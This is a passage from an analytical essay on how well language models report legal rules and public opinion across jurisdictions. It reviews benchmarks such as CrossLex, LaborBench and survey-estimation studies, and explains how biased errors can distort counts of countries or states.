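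In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase. These two rules are similar enough to be confused. In California, the choice is the teenager's, who may be able to cancel the contract.

The benchmark has three tasks. In the single-jurisdiction task, the model must pick the right conclusion for one named place. In the combination task, each option gives a conclusion for all three places, and the model must pick the option in which every conclusion is right. In the matching task, the model gets a pool of conclusions and must assign one to each place, and an answer counts only if every assignment is right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and a score for the legal sources the models cited.

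| Model | Single | Combination | Matching | Citations, single | Citations, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 60.0 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 46.1 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 48.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 52.2 | 25.8 |

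A model can often solve the combination task with less knowledge than the matching task requires. If only one option gives the right conclusion for Germany, a model that knows German law can choose it and ignore the other two places. In the matching task, it has to match every conclusion to a place. Counting countries is more like the matching task, because the total is only as reliable as the individual entries and the model has no finished list to recognize.

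Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognize the right rules without reliably tying them to the right legal system. Claude Opus 4.8's results fit this well. It assigned about 94 percent of individual conclusions correctly and got the whole question right 87 percent of the time, so when it failed, it usually still had one or two of the three places right. GPT-5.6 assigned only about 48 percent of individual conclusions correctly and got the whole question right 44 percent of the time, so when it failed, it must usually have got all three places wrong. Swapping China and Germany, for example, would still have left California right. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shows the same pattern, may therefore have had trouble with the form of the task as well as with the law.

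The way the researchers chose the questions makes the scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro first each answered every question without seeing the expected answer. The researchers kept a question only if all three models agreed and cited suitable sources. Two legally trained reviewers then checked every remaining question. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguous questions, but it also removes questions that language models find difficult. The filter therefore partly explains the scores close to 100 percent on the easier tasks, especially for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are successors of two of the models used for filtering.

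If GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the answers to the matching questions that survived the same filter, it is odd that their successors failed more than half of them. This is another reason to suspect that the form of the task contributed to the low scores, and to treat 43.7 percent as a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.6 confuses countries in ordinary use.

High multiple-choice scores can also be misleading because models can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took nearly 12,000 questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal judges and showed models the four options without the question. He first removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer this way. On the remaining 8,128, GPT-5.6 still picked the right option 52 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The wrong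 options often contain a phrase that no real statute would use, and a model that has read enough law may notice. Most of the 18 models tested gained little or nothing from this, so the shortcut mainly helps strong models. CrossLex's options are also full legal conclusions, so models may be able to use the same shortcut there. The shortcut wouldn't help a chatbot tell a user what most countries do, because the user gives it no options to choose from.

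CrossLex's country results also depend on the size of the model. In the single-jurisdiction task, the best models did almost equally well on the law of all three places. But Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 95 percent on Chinese law and 57 percent on German law. German law is still among the best documented in the world, so CrossLex shows little about how any of these models would do on the law of Laos or Malawi.

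The citation score combines two measures: how many of the sources a model cited were in the answer key, and how many of the key's sources it cited. If P is the first share and R the second, the score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If only one provision is correct and a model cites it along with a wrong one, then P = 0.5 and R = 1, and the model scores 0.67. GPT-5.6 scored 60.0 on single-jurisdiction questions, so its sources were often incomplete or partly wrong even though its answers were nearly always right. A user who checks those sources may reject a correct answer because the cited provision is about something else.

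As a remedy, the researchers tried retrieval, in which a program searches legal texts and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. Their keyword search, which worked across the three bodies of law, improved the models' choice of answers in some cases. It brought only limited gains on a measure that credits sources only when the answer is also right. A model can receive the right German provision and still attribute its conclusion to China.

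### Surveys of all fifty American states

The test closest to counting countries comes from the United States, where lawyers often need to know how many of the 50 states have a certain rule. Every state runs its own unemployment insurance within a federal framework, and lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months on each edition of a 200-page comparison of the states' rules. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a set of questions, many of the form "Does this state have this rule?"

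Without access to the statutes, three models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) answered an average of 54 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, little better than tossing a coin. With retrieval, models averaged 66 percent. Retrieval tended to help more with the law of less populous states. On the study's combined measure, the gain for Idaho was six times the gain for California. This would make sense if the models' training data included more about the law of large states, but the link with population is moderate and the study can't show the cause.

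Hariri and Ho checked 30 responses by hand. The search included the right provision among its five results 93 percent of the time, but even when the model cited the right provision, its yes-or-no answer was correct only 79 percent of the time. Thirty responses are too few for a precise figure, but they suggest that reading the law correctly was a separate problem from finding it.

Publishers of legal databases now sell tools that promise to survey the law of every state within minutes. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, used LaborBench to test two of these tools, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, along with STARA, a research tool that their group at Stanford had helped develop. STARA splits each state's code into provisions and adds the definitions and cross-references that each one depends on. It then discards provisions that lack certain keywords and has a language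 model judge each of the rest. STARA was right 83 percent of the time, Lexis+ AI 64 percent and Westlaw AI 58 percent. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50 percent.

Such errors can change a count, as one question about unemployment benefits shows. To receive benefits, a worker must have earned enough during a "base period", normally the first four of the last five completed quarters. Many states let people who fall short use a different period, usually a more recent one. The Department of Labor listed 38 states with such an alternative but missed Missouri, so the corrected total is 39.

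| Source | States it counted | Correctly included | Wrongly included | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Labor | 38 | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| STARA | 37 | 36 | 1 | 3 |
| Westlaw AI | 49 | 38 | 11 | 1 |
| Lexis+ AI | 19 | 16 | 3 | 23 |

A lawyer using Lexis+ AI would have reported that a minority of states offer an alternative period, while one using Westlaw AI would have reported that almost all do. Westlaw AI wrongly included all 11 states without the rule and left out only South Dakota, which has it. Someone who checked only whether most states have the rule would have found Westlaw AI's answer correct, even though the tool had failed to distinguish states that have the rule from those that don't.

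The researchers found that the official list had many more gaps. In 181 cases, STARA had appeared to credit a state with a rule it did not have, but in 135 of these the rule existed and the government's lawyers had missed it. Correcting for this raises STARA's accuracy to 92 percent. That figure is not comparable with the 58 and 64 percent, because the team did not recheck all of the commercial tools' answers in the same way. On three questions where they did, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false additions proved right, so a full check would probably not have raised its accuracy much. No one rechecked the cases in which neither STARA nor the official list recorded a rule, and some of those may be wrong too.

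Some disagreements were about what counts as having a rule. Several states let unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. The government listed ten such states, and STARA found five more. But California and Washington allow such a programme by law but do not run one, and Minnesota runs an equivalent programme under another name. STARA also reported an outdated formula as Michigan's current method, because the formula is still in the state's code even though it applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. Both problems would arise far more often in a count of countries.

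Repeating a question does not always expose a survey tool's errors. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI 24 questions about which workers are excluded from unemployment insurance, both for all states at once and for three states at a time. Half of Lexis+ AI's answers changed, and its accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent with the smaller groups. Westlaw AI answered yes to all 24 questions both times and was wrong on seven. Changed answers are therefore a reason for doubt, but a tool may repeat an answer only because it tends to answer yes.

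The comparison was not entirely fair to Westlaw AI, which accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that the other tools received. STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules that states such as Utah and Oregon had made by regulation. It also needed about three hours of computing to survey one question across 50 states, or under an hour with several tasks running at once, which is very fast for a legal survey, though slow for a chatbot.

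American states are easier to survey than the world's countries because they share a language, a federal framework and, in this field, much of the wording of their laws. STARA's results suggest that a system can survey laws well if it reads each jurisdiction's law in turn, but someone would first have to collect every country's laws, with their amendments, in a usable form.

### How errors in single countries change a count

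Errors that lean one way distort a count of laws just as they distort a count of opinions. Suppose, with numbers assumed for illustration, that there are 190 states, that 80 of them have a certain rule, and that 110 do not. The true share is 42 percent, so most states lack the rule. If the model misses a share *m* of the states that have it and wrongly credits a share *a* of those that don't, it should count on average

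80 × (1 − m) + 110 × a

Suppose first that the errors are random, and that the model is wrong about one state in ten whether or not the state has the rule. On average, it misses 8 states that have the rule and wrongly adds 11 that don't, for a total of 83. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model reports a false majority, meaning that it wrongly counts most states as having the rule, is about one in a thousand. A model that is wrong about three states in ten would still fall short of a majority on average, with a count of 89, but it would have about a 15 percent chance of reporting a false one.

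Now suppose the model makes 19 errors, as in the first case, but for a different reason. It gives the correct law for the best-documented countries, most of which have the rule. When it lacks information about another country's law, it answers that the country has the rule too. In all 19 errors, it therefore reports the rule in a country that doesn't have it.

| Assumed errors | States it gets right | States it counts | Share |
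|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 80 | 42% |
| Random, one state in ten | 171 | 83 | 44% |
| Random, three states in ten | 133 | 89 | 47% |
| 19 errors, all towards the best-documented rule | 171 | 99 | 52% |

The model in the last row is right about 90 percent of states but wrong about what most states do. Sixteen errors of the kind it made would have been enough to get the majority wrong. The model in the row above is right about only 70 percent of states, yet on average it still correctly reports that most states lack the rule. A user therefore can't judge whether to believe a model's count from a benchmark that gives only overall accuracy.

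As with opinions, errors are less likely to change the answer when the majority is large. If 150 of the 190 states had the rule, 19 errors in the same direction would still leave a count of at least 131, well over half.

In real tests, errors do tend to go in one direction. On the question about base periods, Westlaw AI made 11 false additions and one omission, while Lexis+ AI made three false additions and 23 omissions. Neither tool's errors were clearly biased towards a well-documented rule, since Westlaw AI tended to say yes and Lexis+ AI tended to search too little. The Saudi test comes closer to the assumed case, because models sometimes cited a Saudi article for something that Saudi law does not contain, and several of the trap questions were about rights familiar from the GDPR. But it covered only one country, and the researcher did not report how often the models made this mistake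 about those rights in particular. Measuring the bias in a worldwide count would require testing a model on the same rule in a random sample of countries and reporting its false additions and omissions separately.

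## Effects of giving a model survey data or extra training

Most of the opinion tests so far gave a model a country's name and little else, so its estimates depended on what it had learned in training. The best evidence that models can report on other populations comes from studies in which researchers also supplied real survey results, in the prompt or through further training. In the most successful cases, the models did about as well as standard statistical methods. But the supplied data often contain much of the answer, which makes it harder to tell how much the model contributed.

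### What people think others would pay

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country would. Worldwide, 69 percent were willing, but people thought only 43 percent were.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested whether four models could estimate what people in each country believe about one another's support for climate action. They first gave the models only the country's name, then added facts such as average age, income per person, temperature and the share of people willing to pay. The table shows each model's mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between its estimates and the survey results, in percentage points.

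| Model | Country name only | Name and people's own willingness | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.8 |

The last column is an average over ten random samples, each containing a fifth of the countries. An ordinary regression with the same data had an error of 4.8 points, slightly worse than Claude's. The regression had learned from the true answers in the other four fifths of the countries, while the prompt gave Claude no such examples. A model like Claude could therefore be useful where pollsters have asked people about their own views but not about their neighbours'.

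The result for country names alone is less impressive than it looks. The published regression accounts for about 56 percent of the variation between countries, after a correction for the number of variables. If errors follow a bell curve, someone who gave every country the true average of all 125 would have an error of roughly

4.8 / √(1 − 0.56) ≈ 7.2 points

Claude's error of 7.6 points is no better. Claude deserves some credit for estimating the general level without being given it, but the figure is no evidence that its estimates captured how countries differ.

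GPT-4o mini and Gemini became less accurate when given the survey data. On average, people's estimates of others were 28.7 points below the true share, but with all the data GPT-4o mini put this gap at 15.4 points and Gemini at 14.2. Each model's average error is about as large as its average underestimate of the gap, so both must have underestimated it in nearly every country. Their answers stayed too close to the number in the prompt, as if people judged others fairly well.

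All four models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and fewer internet users. Income per person accounted for 11 to 27 percent of the variation in a model's errors. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this to training text, which comes mainly from rich countries with widespread internet access. Another possible cause is that people's misjudgments vary in size, from 44 points in Guinea to 13 in France. A model that predicted a difference of about 14 points everywhere would be far off in Guinea and almost right in France, even if it had equally little information about both.

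The survey also gives reason to be cautious about the text that models learn from. If people widely underestimate how many others would pay for climate action, much of what they write about "most people" will be wrong, and a model can learn that mistake from their writing.

### Whether the models remembered the survey

Researchers published the survey in February 2024, and the training text of every model except GPT-4o mini extends beyond that date. Powdthavee and Geiger told the models not to rely on remembered statistics, but acknowledge that this instruction cannot prevent them from doing so. To test for memorization, they changed the data in the prompt. In one test, they replaced high figures for willingness with low ones and low ones with high. In another, they gave a rich country's data the name of a poor country, and vice versa. They reasoned that a model that had memorized the results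 should follow the name, while one that worked from the data should follow the numbers.

Swapping the names changed the errors by less than a point. Reversing willingness raised the error by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini, 1.6 for Llama and 0.8 for Claude, though Claude's increase could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that the models, especially Claude and Llama, reason from the data they receive.

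This conclusion is well supported for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, the two models that made poor use of the data, but less so for Claude, the most accurate model. If Claude had relied heavily on the willingness figure, replacing 70 percent with 15 percent should have made its estimate much worse. Claude may have partly ignored a figure that looked implausible for the country, which would require some knowledge of the country. In a separate test, removing the figure raised Claude's error by 1.5 points, so Claude did use it to some extent.

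The size of the error is also a poor way to detect what a model relies on, because it stays the same when an estimate moves from five points too high to five points too low. Reporting how far each estimate moved would have been more informative.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that the models had memorized each country's figures. Those figures appeared only in a chart and on an interactive website, and a model that remembered them would have missed by much less than five points. Gemini did worst, even though its training text is the most recent.

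But a model could have remembered the headline finding, that people greatly underestimate one another, without knowing any country's figure. Claude and Llama, both trained on text from after the survey came out, put the average difference at 27.3 and 24.0 points, close to the true 28.7. GPT-4o mini, trained only on earlier text, gave an estimate that was far too low, but so did Gemini, so the training date can't be the whole explanation. To settle this, researchers would have to use a survey conducted after the models were trained.

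Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that adding information about Americans' attitudes to the prompt did not reliably make a model's estimates of their survey answers more accurate, and sometimes made them less accurate. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to report such failures, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini failed in a similar way on the climate survey.

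### From national figures to groups within a country

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) gave a different task to two newer and much stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The models received a country's overall answers to a survey question and estimated how a group within that country, such as women or people over 65, had answered. The data came from about 40 European countries.

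Imam scored the estimates by total variation distance, which is

TVD = ½ Σ |estimated share − actual share|, summed over the answer options

Suppose that 50 percent of a group answered yes, 38 percent no and 12 percent "don't know", and that a model estimated 60, 30 and 10 percent. The differences are 10, 8 and 2 points. Half their sum is 10 points, so the distance is 0.10. One in ten of the estimated answers would have to move to another option to match the real ones.

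Imam trained a model on more than 12 million published results. On 1,000 results from questions that were new to that model, its average distance was 0.047, compared with 0.037 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.033 for Opus 5.5. Repeating the national figure for every group gave an average distance of 0.056 on a larger set of new questions. The two sets appear about equally hard, so Opus 5.5's error was roughly 40 percent lower than the error from repeating the national figure.

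That is a real gain, and it contrasts with Wang's finding that a small model does not revise its assumption about a country when it is given more information about a person. On opinion surveys, when the Claude models moved a group's answers away from the national figure, they moved them in the right direction 87 to 88 percent of the time. But most of the accuracy still came from the national figure, which users asking about most countries don't have. The test shows that Claude can adjust a known national result for a group, but not whether it could have estimated the national result.

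Imam founded Bineric AI, which sells a simulation platform built on the trained model. Imam therefore has a reason to favour that model, which makes the finding that Claude beat it on new questions more believable than the opposite result would have been. But Imam does not name the data's sources or release the data, so nobody else can check whether Claude had already seen the results. A simple method also came close to Claude on a set made up mostly of questions repeated from earlier years. Adding each group's previous difference from the national figure to the new national figure scored 0.041, against 0.037 to 0.039 for Claude.

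How a question is asked also matters. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, asked GPT-4o mini 84 questions about American politics in two ways. They either had it answer 20 times as a member of a group, such as conservative white women, or asked it once what percentage of the group would choose each answer. Asking for percentages gave the more accurate result in 77 percent of cases. When the model answered as individuals, its answers were far too uniform, which can make a divided group look united. The model may have seen summaries of the survey in training, but this would not by itself explain why one way of asking worked better. The result suggests that it is better to ask a model what share of Nigerians would agree than to ask it to answer as a Nigerian.

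### Training on survey answers

Developers can also train a model on survey results. Ramezani and Xu tried this in 2023 with GPT-2, a small model that was already old. They turned survey answers into sentences of the form "A person in [Country] believes [Topic] is [Moral rating]" and trained the model to predict them. They then tested it on combinations of country and topic it had not seen.

| Left out of the training data | Correlation with the World Values Survey before | After | Correlation with English speakers' norms after (0.80 before) |
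|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of country and topic | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| A fifth of the countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| A fifth of the topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Training made the model much better at reporting moral views across countries, but somewhat worse at reporting those of the English speakers it had matched before. It still did better on Western countries than on others. The 0.76 correlation for new countries is less impressive than it looks, because it pools all the topics and so, like the one in *EvalMORAAL*, depends on knowledge of topics as well as of countries. The model did much worse on topics it had not been trained on.

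Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven somewhat newer models to predict the whole range of answers in a country instead of the average. They adjusted each model to reduce

loss = Σ P(people) × log ( P(people) / P(model) ), summed over the answer options

where P(people) is the share of people who chose an option and P(model) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is zero when the two match exactly. The models learned from 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries, and the team tested them on other countries, other questions or both.

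The table shows the results for the chat version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. A score of 1 means the predicted and actual answers have the same distribution. For the last column, the team replaced the correct country's name with that of a randomly chosen country.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, random country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, new African countries | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
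| New questions, familiar countries | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| New questions, new African countries | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

New questions were again harder than new countries. Cao and colleagues also found that the trained models depended more on the country's name than the untrained ones did, which they take as a sign that the models had learned about national differences. The last column shows that these differences were the smaller part of what Llama learned. Averaged over all the tests, the seven models kept between 47 and 90 percent of their improvement when the prompt named a random country, so much of what they learned was how people in general answer surveys.

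Both trained and untrained models also made countries look more alike than they are, which can make a narrow majority look like a consensus. On the Pew Research Center's surveys, the trained Llama picked a country's most common answer 56 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 45 to 47 percent before training. The researchers advise against using such models in place of surveys today.

The study offers limited evidence about morals because its new questions were about political participation and political systems. The team used the survey's questions on religion and ethics only to monitor the training, and reports no test results for them. One of the study's comparisons is also hard to believe. On familiar questions, using the average of the training countries as the prediction for each African country scored only 0.51, while the trained Llama scored 0.83 with a random country's name in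 the prompt. Neither method knows which country it is predicting, so they should score about the same. In Wang's study, an average of neighbouring countries beat the model on nearly every question. Someone should recheck this study's 0.51 baseline before concluding that training beats simple methods.

Imam's results confirm that such training does not carry over well to unfamiliar questions. The trained model did slightly worse than the plain national figure on four groups of surveys outside the main types it had learned from. On a study of attitudes to migration, for example, its distance was 0.051, compared with 0.042 for the national figure. A developer who trained a chatbot on the World Values Survey could therefore expect better answers about the 19 kinds of conduct in that survey, but not necessarily about surrogacy or eating meat.

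### Looking the figures up

A chatbot that can search the web may not need to estimate what most societies believe if someone has already surveyed them. When it answers from memory that most countries accept divorce, it is repeating or piecing together what it learned in training. It could instead find a survey, name it, list the countries with a majority in favour and count them, so that a reader can check each step.

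Seeing survey data during its original training is not enough to make a model report the results accurately. Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from the website of Pew's 2013 survey, so it had evidently seen the page. But its ratings and ranking of the countries did not match Pew's.

There seems to be no published test of whether search-enabled assistants report moral opinion correctly across many countries. The closest evidence comes from one country and from models that developers have since replaced. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compares answers that models gave almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign with five national polls. The models had to predict the share of voters who would tell exit pollsters they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

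All nine versions that gave usable answers about Harris overestimated her popularity. Their median estimate was about 60 percent, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it above 80 percent. Errors for Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Search access did not consistently reduce the errors. Models with search changed their answers more often, but the answers still leaned in the same direction.

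The models were asked for a forecast and were not told to find and report current polls, so a model could search, read the polls and still predict something else. The test therefore shows that access to search does not ensure that a model uses what it finds. It is weaker evidence of how a current assistant would behave if a user told it to quote the latest poll.

Current assistants are good at finding recent facts. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 2,100 questions about that day's BBC news from six regional services. The best got more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, but accuracy was 11 to 13 percent lower when they had to answer in their own words. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that, in the same test, accuracy was lowest on news from the Hindi service and fell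 sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. False premises matter here because people often ask questions that assume a consensus exists, such as why most societies condemn something.

A model can also find the right source and still misuse it. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) tests research agents that search many documents and write a report. Its tasks concern company and industry figures, but they resemble a count of countries. According to its developers, such agents have more trouble with multi-step calculations, judging their own certainty and reconciling sources that disagree than with finding the documents. Similarly, in the tests of American state law, search often found the right provision, but the model then misread it.

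A citation can also make a sentence look better supported than it is. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives an example from a research agent's report on food in Japan. The agent cited a study for the claim that consumers would pay more for safer food, and added that this supported a plausible route to higher spending on food. The material the agent had collected did not support two parts of that sentence. A reader who clicked on the link would find a real study about Japanese consumers and might not check any further.

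Even if a model reads a survey correctly, it still has to account for the countries the survey left out. Suppose a survey covers 125 countries, and most people in 90 of them support some policy. That is 72 percent of the countries surveyed, but only 45 percent of the 199 on Amnesty International's list. Depending on opinion in the other 74, the true share could be anywhere from 45 to 82 percent. The model would be correct to write "most countries surveyed," but dropping "surveyed" would make the claim a guess about the other 74.

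Some of the 90 may be doubtful too. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a country where 52 percent said yes may not have a majority in favour. A model with a calculator will add up the 90 countries correctly, but it can't remove this uncertainty. A careful answer would include how many are within three points of 50 percent.
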